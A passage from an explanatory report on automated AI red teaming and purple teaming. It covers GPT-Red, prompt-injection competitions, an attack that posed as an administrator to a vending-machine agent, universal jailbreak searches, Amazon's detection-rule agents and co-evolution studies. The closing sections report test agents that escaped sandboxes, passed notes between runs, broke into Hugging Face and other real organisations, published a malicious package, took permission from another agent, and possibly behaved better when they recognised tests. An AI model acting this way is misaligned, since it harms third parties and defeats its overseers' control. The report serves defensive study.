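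In self-play against a single defender, the attacker often fell back on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied population of its earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. An attack that works on one model may fail on another, so the attacker benefits from probing each opponent for its particular weaknesses. In one experiment, the researchers trained an early version against nine fixed models, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific models.

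The population probably also helps because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), researchers trained a small attacker directly against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Its success rate was 0%, so no attempt scored better than any other and the attacker had nothing to learn from.

OpenAI hopes for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model gives the next attacker better training, and that attacker then helps make the following model more robust. This works only as long as each new attacker starts out strong enough to succeed occasionally. GPT-Red had the advantage of starting from a frontier model, and a company training its own small attacker may not be able to get this cycle started.

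### From GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6

OpenAI uses the finished attacker to write attacks for training its products and to test those products afterwards. For GPT-5.6, the researchers generated a large set of injections with GPT-Red and measured how often each one worked. They used the weaker half to train GPT-5.6 and kept the stronger half for the test. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents, to see whether the resistance would carry over to tasks not covered in training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks.

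OpenAI would have learned little from testing a model on the attacks used to train it, since a model can learn to recognise particular tricks. The harder half of the attacks is a better test, though they still come from the same attacker as the training examples. OpenAI had already trained earlier products on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

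One of those predecessors discovered a new class of attack that OpenAI named "fake chain-of-thought", after the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Outside researchers independently found the same class at about the same time. The discovery shows that a trained attacker can find attacks its makers had not thought of, which a library of known attacks cannot do.

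### 84% against 13%

OpenAI's best-known result compares GPT-Red with people, using human attacks from a public competition in 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered assistants with tools, coding agents, and agents that operate a screen. Participants controlled one fixed piece of text, such as a marketing email, and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

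OpenAI rebuilt the competition's test environment internally, removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

Part of the gap comes from GPT-Red's access to the defender, which lets it test drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human competitors when it had to write its attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts too, and GPT-Red did better still. But the competitors could also try their attacks and see the response before submitting, so this access does not explain the whole gap.

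It is less clear what the 13% measures, because the announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. If it is an average, it describes a typical human attack rather than the best that the 464 participants achieved between them. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. OpenAI did not compare GPT-Red with a small team of professionals working only on GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red's tools, which would be a harder opponent.

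The competition's organisers had also already decided where the attack would go and what it should achieve, so GPT-Red only had to find text that worked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In the earlier trial on the university network, the hardest part for ARTEMIS was recognising where to look, which the competition's format did not require.

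### A vending machine and ten coding tasks

A trial in OpenAI's office came closer to a real attack. The company Andon Labs had installed a vending machine there whose business is run by an AI agent called Vendy. Vendy chats with customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation that closely resembled it, but only incomplete knowledge of the model and software behind it. It had three goals:

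- to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50
- to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50
- to cancel another customer's order

GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation, then sent its chosen attack to the live agent. It achieved all three goals. In the published example, it did so by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it published the results. This shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the real system, which is useful for a company that doesn't want to experiment on the agent that takes its customers' orders. However, this is a single case, and the simulation was good. An attacker without a faithful copy would have to practise on the live agent, where somebody might notice the odd messages.

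In the third test, GPT-Red tried to make the coding agent Codex, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red could choose the order, return to a scenario later and use what it learned in one scenario on the others. The researchers ran GPT-Red three times and an ordinary GPT-5.5 three times in the same software. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones, using less text.

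This comparison is in some ways more informative than the one with people, because both attackers had the same tools and starting point and differed only in their training. A company whose assistant has never faced a serious attack could learn a lot from an ordinary model in a good scaffold, because the special training only starts to matter once the easy weaknesses are gone.

### What GPT-Red does badly

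GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages, attacks through images, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reported that human testers would continue to cover multi-message and image attacks. GPT-Red can still produce some image attacks, because it can use an image generator. One of its published attacks is a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a false web address.

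The gap in long conversations may matter little for the furniture company's assistant, which answers one email at a time. It matters more for a customer-service chatbot that talks to the same person for half an hour, because an attacker has time to build up to a request gradually. Even if GPT-Red found no problems with such a chatbot, most of these gradual attacks would remain untested. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called the results promising but added that human expertise remains critical, in comments that SiliconANGLE cited from *MIT Technology Review*.

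OpenAI does not release GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it sells, because it would be as useful to criminals as to testers. So nobody outside the company can rerun the comparison with people or try GPT-Red on another developer's model. Other companies benefit from it only if they build their products on OpenAI's models, and even then GPT-Red has not tested the tools and permissions they add.

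### Attackers that other companies can build

A company that wants its own attack model may have goals that no ready-made classifier covers. In the NVIDIA study *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to pursue any attack goal that a user describes in plain language. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request, and wrote the marking scheme that a judge model used during training.

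On goals from its training, the best version of the attacking model succeeded 85% of the time, up from about 34% before training. On new goals it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%, so training helped there too, but much less. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on new goals but scored lower overall. The 85% and 29% figures are not strictly comparable, because a judge model scored the training goals and fixed programs scored the new ones. The success rate on some new goals was zero because the goal had changed during preparation, and the program was checking for something other than what the model was attempting.

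*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent built by the researchers' company, Dreadnode, which sells security tools for AI. The agent draws on a library of more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, rather than on a model trained to attack. A tester says in ordinary language what to test, and the agent picks the methods, runs them, scores the answers and writes the report. Testers who use existing toolkits, such as Microsoft's PyRIT or NVIDIA's garak, have to write or configure much of this themselves, and Dreadnode says its agent cuts the work from weeks to hours.

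The evidence for that is one test of Meta's model Llama Scout, which took about three hours and made 674 attacks on 68 goals. The three researchers made no comparison with expert testers, and they expect a full assessment to take days. Their reported success rate of 85% corresponds to 573 findings, but their own breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks that the model refused. The rate is about 60% if only full jailbreaks are counted. The time saved on setting up tests is still plausible, and it may matter more to a small company than a better attacker would.

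In 2025, Google DeepMind published work on defending Gemini, its main model, against injected instructions. Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier research that either prompted an untrained model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few settings. Developers can also use a trained attacker from outside, such as Shade, from the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian and colleagues mention that Shade has featured in evaluations of frontier models. Microsoft emphasised the role of people in July 2026, when *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presented an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts who help test AI systems.

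### Searching for a master key

GPT-Red attacks a model, but a commercial product also has safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. The most valuable attack on these safeguards is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that combined reinforcement learning with other optimisation methods. It used over 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one GPU running for about 80 years.

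OpenAI used CyberGym, the set of real software vulnerabilities that Microsoft also used for MDASH, to test the best jailbreak it found. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could still complete 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attacker could complete none of the tasks with that jailbreak, but human testers at the UK AI Security Institute kept finding other jailbreaks.

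Anthropic followed in November 2026 with Anvil, an automated system built on its Claude model that looks for weaknesses in the safeguards around AI models. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported Anthropic's results in three areas (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026). In biology, Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. In cybersecurity, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In the third area, it found its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

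In one bounty programme for a biology classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil's speed advantage looks large enough to hold under most ways of counting requests. Anthropic built both Anvil and Claude, so it is unclear whether Anvil would do as well against another developer's safeguards.

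### Many attacks, or one attack many times

After reinforcement learning, the 2022 question-writing model used the same word in most of its questions, and a faster attacker can produce many repeats much sooner. Padmakumar and colleagues found that training did not automatically make attacks more varied, and that the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than the trained model's. Adding a reward for variety sometimes helped, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

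In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 2026) reported research in which training on more injection attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warned that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated. Ten thousand successful attack emails to the furniture company's assistant might exploit ten thousand weaknesses or only one, so someone has to sort them by weakness before using them to train a defence.

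## Continuous purple teaming: from a successful attack to a tested defence

In continuous purple teaming, every attack that gets through leads to a change in the defences, and the team repeats the attack after later changes to check that the new defence still works. The purple exercise that financial regulators ask for happens once, at the end of a long covert test. A company that uses AI agents for both attack and defence can complete the cycle in an afternoon.

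Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses AI agents to anticipate and counter cyber threats* is one of the more detailed accounts of such a system. It describes Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA), which began at an internal hackathon in August 2024. Within 48 hours the engineers had a prototype that found a loophole in a detection rule and wrote a better rule. Amazon made the system public in November 2025. ATA can test more than 200 attack techniques in 90 minutes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon details internal ATA cybersecurity automation system* (2025), which relayed a report in *Wired*.

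ATA is a graph of specialised agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Red-team agents carry out attacks. Blue-team agents check whether the existing rules detect those attacks, and write new rules where they don't.

Amazon's main published example is the reverse shell written in Python. A shell is a text interface for giving a computer commands. Firewalls usually stop outsiders from connecting to one, so an intruder who can already run code on a machine makes that machine connect outwards to the intruder's server and take commands from it. Most servers have Python, and the same connection can take many forms, so these attacks are hard to detect.

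### One turn of the loop

The loop starts with choosing a technique, usually from ATT&CK. Several governments' cybersecurity agencies recommend a manual version of the loop in an advisory reproduced by Validato, a security testing company. The team picks a technique, identifies the tools that should stop it, runs the technique and analyses how the tools performed. It then repeats this for the remaining tools and adjusts its people, processes and technology. *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that ATT&CK does not document every adversary behaviour. A team that picks only from ATT&CK will therefore miss some behaviours.

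The choice can also depend too much on information the defence already has. In *CyberLLM* (2026), a system for protecting car software, the red agents use the same rule base as the defence agents and start from the same scan results. Their attacks can show what an intruder might do with the flaws the scanners found, but will rarely expose flaws the scanners missed.

Next, the red agents run the attack in a copy of the production systems. ATA creates temporary, isolated environments that resemble Amazon's own but contain no customer data, and its agents run real commands there. If a command fails, they analyse the error and try again, usually succeeding within three attempts. In a joint advisory quoted in QA Financial's *test automation recommended by cyber security agencies*, CISA and its counterparts in Canada, the UK and Australia have recommended testing continually "at scale, in a production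 environment". Testing in production is riskier than testing in a copy, but a copy can become out of date.

An attack can also fail in the copy for reasons unrelated to the defences. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attack agents on five versions of a simulated company network that differed only in their network addresses, then tested them on a sixth. The new addresses alone made some agents do much worse. Agents that used a ready-made language model performed best, though they sometimes got stuck repeating an action or attempting impossible ones.

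The blue agents then look for the attack in the telemetry. In ATA, every action a red agent reports has to match a timestamped log entry from a particular machine, so an agent gets no credit for a command it never ran. The log entry proves that the command ran, but not that it worked. For example, ARTEMIS wrongly treated a failed login on the university network as successful, and that attempt could also have left a genuine log entry.

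If the logs contain no trace of the attack, the machine may not record that kind of event, or the record may never have reached the database. After one of its red teams attacked an organisation, CISA reported that the organisation had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively. A new detection rule won't work until somebody fixes the logging.

Once the traces are there, the agents write a detection rule or tighten an existing one. If the furniture company writes a rule that matches the exact text of one reverse shell, an intruder who words the commands differently will get past it. CISA's red team found a similar weakness in the organisation it tested, where reliance on "known-bad" patterns made alternative techniques harder to detect. A broader rule that flags every Python program that connects to the outside and runs commands will catch more intruders, but it will also flag the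 script that orders new stock every night.

The agents therefore test the rule on variants of the attack and on normal activity. ATA runs 10 to 30 variations at once, and testing a rule takes one to three hours. A person then has to approve the rule before it goes into production. A reviewer who knows about the stock script could object at this point, but one with fifty rules to approve may not read any of them carefully.

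Some commercial systems go further towards fixing problems automatically. AWS's *black hat 2026* programme presented Continuum, a product of Amazon's cloud division, as a continuous loop that includes "autonomous remediation". *AWS lâche les IA Mythos et GPT-6 Cyber sur les agents fantômes* (Boero, 2026) reported that in December 2026 AWS extended it to attacks in progress. An automatic response is clearly useful during a real intrusion, but it also makes a false alarm more harmful. A rule that blocks programs could stop the stock orders, whereas one that only raises alerts would waste an analyst's time.

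The team repeats the attack after deployment, and again after every change to the software, the logging or the rule, to check that the rule works with production's log formats and settings. Amazon says its whole workflow takes about four hours instead of weeks, a reduction of 96%. That implies about 100 hours for the manual version, or two and a half working weeks.

### What 64 variants and one hour of logs can support

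In the reverse-shell study, ATA's red agents first ran 37 variations successfully, some using techniques new to Amazon. The system then generated 64 variants to test Amazon's detection rule and developed an improved one. On those variants and one hour of production audit data, the new rule caught every variant and raised no false alerts (precision and recall of 1.00). The press reported this result as detections that "proved to be 100% effective".

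ATA generated the 64 variants itself, and many may be very similar, so the perfect recall is weaker evidence than it would be for a random sample of the Python reverse shells that intruders use. For such a sample, it would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rule misses fewer than 5% of those shells. Amazon does not report holding back any variants while the agents were writing the rule, so the test may partly measure how well the rule fits examples the agents had already seen. Amazon also gives no score for the old rule on the same variants, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

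The perfect precision is weaker evidence than the perfect recall. An hour of Amazon's logs may cover a great many machines, but it leaves out activity at other times, such as nightly backups, month-end accounting and most software releases. A rule that raises one false alert a day has a 96% chance of raising none in a given hour.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. With 64 attacks in the sample, one false alert would have left precision at 98%. In production, suppose the same rule raises one false alert a day and the company suffers one real reverse shell a year. Then 365 of the year's 366 alerts are false, and precision is below 0.3%. One false alert a day might still be acceptable, so for most companies the number of false alerts per day is more useful than precision on a mixture of test attacks and normal logs.

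Amazon reports that ATA achieved consistent improvements over several independent runs, which makes a lucky result less likely. The study gives good reason to think that the new rule closes the gaps ATA found, but the same agents could overlook the same kinds of variant in every run. Amazon could test the rule further by asking testers who had not seen it to write fresh variants, and by running it over a few weeks of stored logs.

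### RuleForge starts from published attacks

Another Amazon system, RuleForge, writes rules for attacks that others have already made public. It replaced a manual process, described in Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale*, in which an analyst found public exploit code for a vulnerability, studied it, wrote a rule, tuned the rule on traffic logs and passed it to a colleague for review. The US national database published more than 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025. An internal team could have written rules by hand for fewer than one in 15 of the serious ones, according to Garg, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *RuleForge*.

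Every week RuleForge collects public templates that describe how to exploit particular flaws through requests to a web server. It ranks them, with priority for flaws that criminals already use. For each flaw, a model writes five candidate rules in parallel and can revise each one up to five times. The candidates then go through five checks:

1. A model writes seven malicious and three harmless requests, and the rule has to classify at least eight of the ten correctly.
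2. A judge model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or to flag the wrong thing.
3. The rule runs over real web traffic, up to five billion records a month, and has to match between 10 and 500 internet addresses.
4. More than 70% of those addresses must already have a bad reputation.
5. A security engineer reviews the rule.

The first check allows two errors because the model sometimes mislabels its own test requests, so a rule can flag two of the three harmless requests and still pass. The checks on real traffic are much stronger than ATA's check against a single hour of logs, and they involve attackers that Amazon did not invent. But they apply only to rules that don't inspect the body of a request. If nobody has started to exploit a flaw, they may also reject a correct rule for it because the rule matches too few addresses.

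Garg and colleagues first had the model that wrote the rules rate its confidence in them. The ratings always fell between 0.7 and 0.9, so they did not help separate good rules from bad. They then had a separate model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge the rules on two questions based on what human reviewers look for: how likely the rule is to miss malicious requests, and how likely it is to target something that merely tends to accompany the attack. Asking about faults worked better than asking whether the rule was right.

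On 100 rules, the judge achieved an AUROC of 0.75, which means it scores a random good rule higher than a random bad one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule counted as good if it passed the check on address reputations, so the figure measures how well the judge predicts the result of that check rather than an engineer's verdict.

Amazon also ran RuleForge twice on 50 vulnerabilities, with and without the judge. With the judge, it produced the same number of good rules, 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. Amazon's article cites the 67% as evidence for separating the writer from the judge, but the comparison run had no judge, only the synthetic requests, so it can't show that a separate judge is better than a model judging its own rules. The writer's high ratings for nearly everything it wrote are better evidence for separation.

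The judge's explanations also matter because RuleForge uses them to revise rejected rules. They agreed with a human expert's reasoning for six of nine rules, and the judge was overconfident on the other three. Amazon's article presents this result as a success, but Garg and colleagues point out that six out of nine is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They also acknowledge that Claude models both write and judge the rules, which may bias the judge in favour of the writer. In another rule-writing system, described in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026), the writer and judge can even be the same model, and the judge isn't meant to catch hallucinations. Rules from such a system need testing against real logs or traffic before anyone relies on them.

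In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge had a "336% productivity advantage" over manual rule writing, which, taken literally, means more than four rules for every one that people wrote. Amazon limited the number of vulnerabilities that RuleForge processed to avoid overwhelming the engineers who review the rules. Faster rule writing will not help much more until review also gets faster, or until the earlier checks are good enough for engineers to skip some reviews.

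RuleForge also depends on other people writing the templates. In a small trial with ten vulnerabilities described in ordinary text, it wrote eight rules, and human reviewers considered four usable.

### When attackers and defenders evolve together

Amazon says ATA uses "adversarial multiagent reinforcement learning", but does not explain in its article how either side learns. GPT-Red's self-play is based on the same general idea, called co-evolution, which other researchers have studied in more detail.

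Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, compared this with one-sided training in a simulated network. They evolved teams of attackers and defenders by repeatedly varying the programs that controlled them and keeping the better ones. A side reached higher scores and held them for longer against a fixed opponent than against one that was also evolving, where results fluctuated. If a company's defences score very well against the same AI attacker every month, the scores may be high partly because the attacker is fixed.

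Training against varied attackers seems to help a defender even against a familiar one. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a network defender trained against two attackers did slightly better than one trained against a single attacker, even when both faced that single attacker.

Training alongside a defender also helps the attacker. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that an attacker trained alone drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, while one trained with a defender kept producing varied attacks. With GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was still learning than against a frozen one.

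In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains hold against new attacks. They first rewrote 48 prompt injections from AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents, so that each malicious request looked like part of the job and took effect several steps later. The attacker's goal stayed the same. One existing defence, TSGuard, let through 8.3% of the original attacks but 54.2% of the rewritten ones.

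CoDeL trains its defender in rounds. In each round, an attacking program searches for injections that still work, favouring those the defender is slowest to act on, and the defender then trains on them. As in GPT-Red's training, the defender has to refuse the injection and continue the user's task. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%.

When Yang and colleagues froze the set of attacks instead, the success rate fell faster, to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero. But in the final evaluation, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against this defender, compared with 4.2% against the co-evolved one. A team that compared the two defenders only by its own attacker's success rate during training would therefore have chosen the weaker one.

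The researchers then tried the co-evolved defender on two unfamiliar sets of attacks that adapt to the defence they face. The attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 8.1% on one set and 12.4% on the other, so most of the gain held. The best of the other defences in the comparison let through 18.9% and 17.5%. Both sets use AgentDojo's tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the defender would protect agents that do a different kind of work.

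Co-evolution also needs upkeep. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that a defence that works by retraining a model needs more training whenever the attacks or the underlying model change. Storing lessons from past attacks in an agent's memory avoids the retraining, but an attacker may be able to plant false lessons there. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and evolves the security policy and the rules around it. It tests them on attacks that were not used to develop them and measures whether the agent can still do its normal work.

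### ACEA, an arena for attackers and defenders

Each of these studies built its own attacker and defender. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) presents a platform that can run any attack tool against any defence tool on the same chatbot. In each round, the attacker writes a message, and the defender can block it, rewrite it or let it through. The defender can also filter the chatbot's reply. A judge model then scores the round.

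The chatbot holds fake secrets, such as account numbers, so the judge can distinguish a leak of these secrets from plausible details the chatbot made up. When the defender blocks a message, ACEA still runs it through the chatbot and scores the undelivered reply. This shows whether the defence stopped a dangerous attack or one that would have failed anyway.

ACEA also records whether the defence or the chatbot itself stopped each attack. In one run, a deliberately minimal defence achieved a perfect defence rate over thirty rounds without blocking anything, because the chatbot refused all thirty attacks. An attack on an ordinary network may likewise fail because someone has patched the machine, so its failure does not show that the detection rule works.

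Shen and colleagues ran one attacker against two defences, a three-stage classifier and the minimal filter, each with a large and a small model behind it. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded against three of the chatbots.

| Defence | Model behind it | GPT-4o chatbot | Gemini 2.5 Pro chatbot | Ministral 3B chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage classifier | large | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
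| Three-stage classifier | small | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimal filter | large | 4.4% | 0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal filter | small | 13.3% | 0% | 70.0% |

The chatbot's own model had the largest effect on how often attacks succeeded. With the same weak defence, the attacker never succeeded against one chatbot but succeeded in 70% of rounds against another. The design of the defence had the second-largest effect, and the model used in the defence mattered only when the design was weak. A company can therefore learn little about its filter by testing it with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

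These results are rough. ACEA had not recorded which model ran each chatbot, so the researchers worked it out afterwards from request logs, and they were less certain about Gemini. Most figures come from a single run of thirty rounds. When the researchers repeated the test of the weakest defence against GPT-4o three times, the attacker succeeded in 20%, 0% and 20% of rounds.

Despite its name, ACEA (Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena) does not train either side. After each round, it gives both tools optional hints about what worked. The main experiment had no comparison run without hints, so the results can't show whether the hints made either side better. The results also don't show whether any improvement would carry over to a new opponent. Shen and colleagues leave a systematic study across models and opponents to future work.

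### Measures, and how they mislead

A team that runs the loop continuously can track technique coverage, time to detect, time to fix, and regressions. Technique coverage is the share of techniques for which a detection rule has passed its test. A rule for reverse shells adds the same amount to coverage whether it catches one variant or all 64. Coverage also rises quickly if the team starts with the easiest techniques. ATA's figure of 200 techniques in 90 minutes measures how fast it runs tests, not how many of the attacks the defences caught.

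The average time to detect usually leaves out attacks that nobody detected. Suppose the furniture company's defences catch five of ten test attacks, each after two minutes. A new rule then catches a sixth attack after an hour. The average rises from two minutes to almost twelve, even though the defences have improved.

Automated intruders also make average detection times harder to interpret. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that made 56 requests to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, as part of a campaign that lasted 16 days. Detection within five minutes would have been excellent for the campaign but far too late for that burst. The number of attacks that defenders stopped before the attacker reached the goal is a more useful measure.

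Time to fix depends on what counts as a fix. ATA produces a tested detection rule in four hours, but the rule doesn't repair whatever let the intruder run code on the server. A team under pressure to reduce time to fix will also be tempted to write narrow rules, which are quick to test and easy to evade. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) includes time to contain among its proposed measures for AI agents, which shifts attention from writing the rule to limiting the damage.

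A regression is an attack that the defences used to catch and now miss. A month without regressions may mean that the defences held, or that the stored attacks stopped working because the test environment no longer includes the program they exploit. The team therefore needs log evidence that the attack ran each time it is repeated. The team should also repeat the tests on normal activity, because a software update can make an old rule start flagging legitimate programs.

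In tests of AI products, random variation alone can look like a regression. If ACEA's three repeated runs had been nightly tests, the team would have recorded a fix on the second night and a regression on the third, although nobody had changed the defence. If every round had the same 13% chance of success (the average over the three runs), a run of thirty rounds would produce no successes only about 1% of the time. The rounds within a run are probably not independent, since the attacker builds on what it has just tried. The team would therefore learn more from several separate runs than from one long run with the same total number of rounds.

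## Keeping the AI attacker within its permitted scope

An AI attacker that runs continuously can disrupt a live service, break into a system it isn't authorised to test, or be steered by the system it is testing. Lin and colleagues considered three dangers before running agents on the university network: a large scan can slow a service as badly as a deliberate flood of traffic, a database test can change or delete records, and a working exploit can expose private data. Human testers create the same risks, but agents work faster and may miss signs that they have reached systems the company doesn't own. For example, the furniture company's network has links to a payroll provider and a delivery firm, neither of which has agreed to a test.

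In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real companies during tests. The tests all measured how well new models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal package service, which was connected to the internet.

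OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents found ways to reach the internet through that service and used it to pass notes between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. In July they used credentials they had found exposed online, together with previously unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, and they obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

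Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual credential use on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. But one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant those findings were. They had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

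OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to agents that would not give up on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Most agents already had their flag but kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

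Agents also accepted permission from one another. One had paused because attacking Hugging Face seemed outside its task, but it continued when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, examined the same events from outside the company.

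OpenAI paused part of its training and began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

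### Irregular's test networks

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of them. In those runs, the models had to find a flag on a fictional company's network, in test environments built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms.

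In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. In the third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

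The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter that the earliest of these incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It revised that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing,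 and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed over whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being better at recognising a test. If the models were only recognising tests, a company could not rely on them to show the same restraint on its real network.

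Models from other developers had also escaped from Irregular's environments. OpenAI (2026) announced on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta made a similar admission, according to The News. Google confirmed three cases from May. In each case, its model stopped after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. According to the blogger Simon Willison, Google knew about the cases in July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

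Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different ones. Irregular reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That rate may still be too high for a company that tests continuously. At one in 10,000, a company running 20 agent sessions a night would have about an even chance of at least one incident in a year.

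Irregular disabled the scenario and expanded human review of what models do during tests. It also plans to check fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models until testers had adopted stricter practices.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

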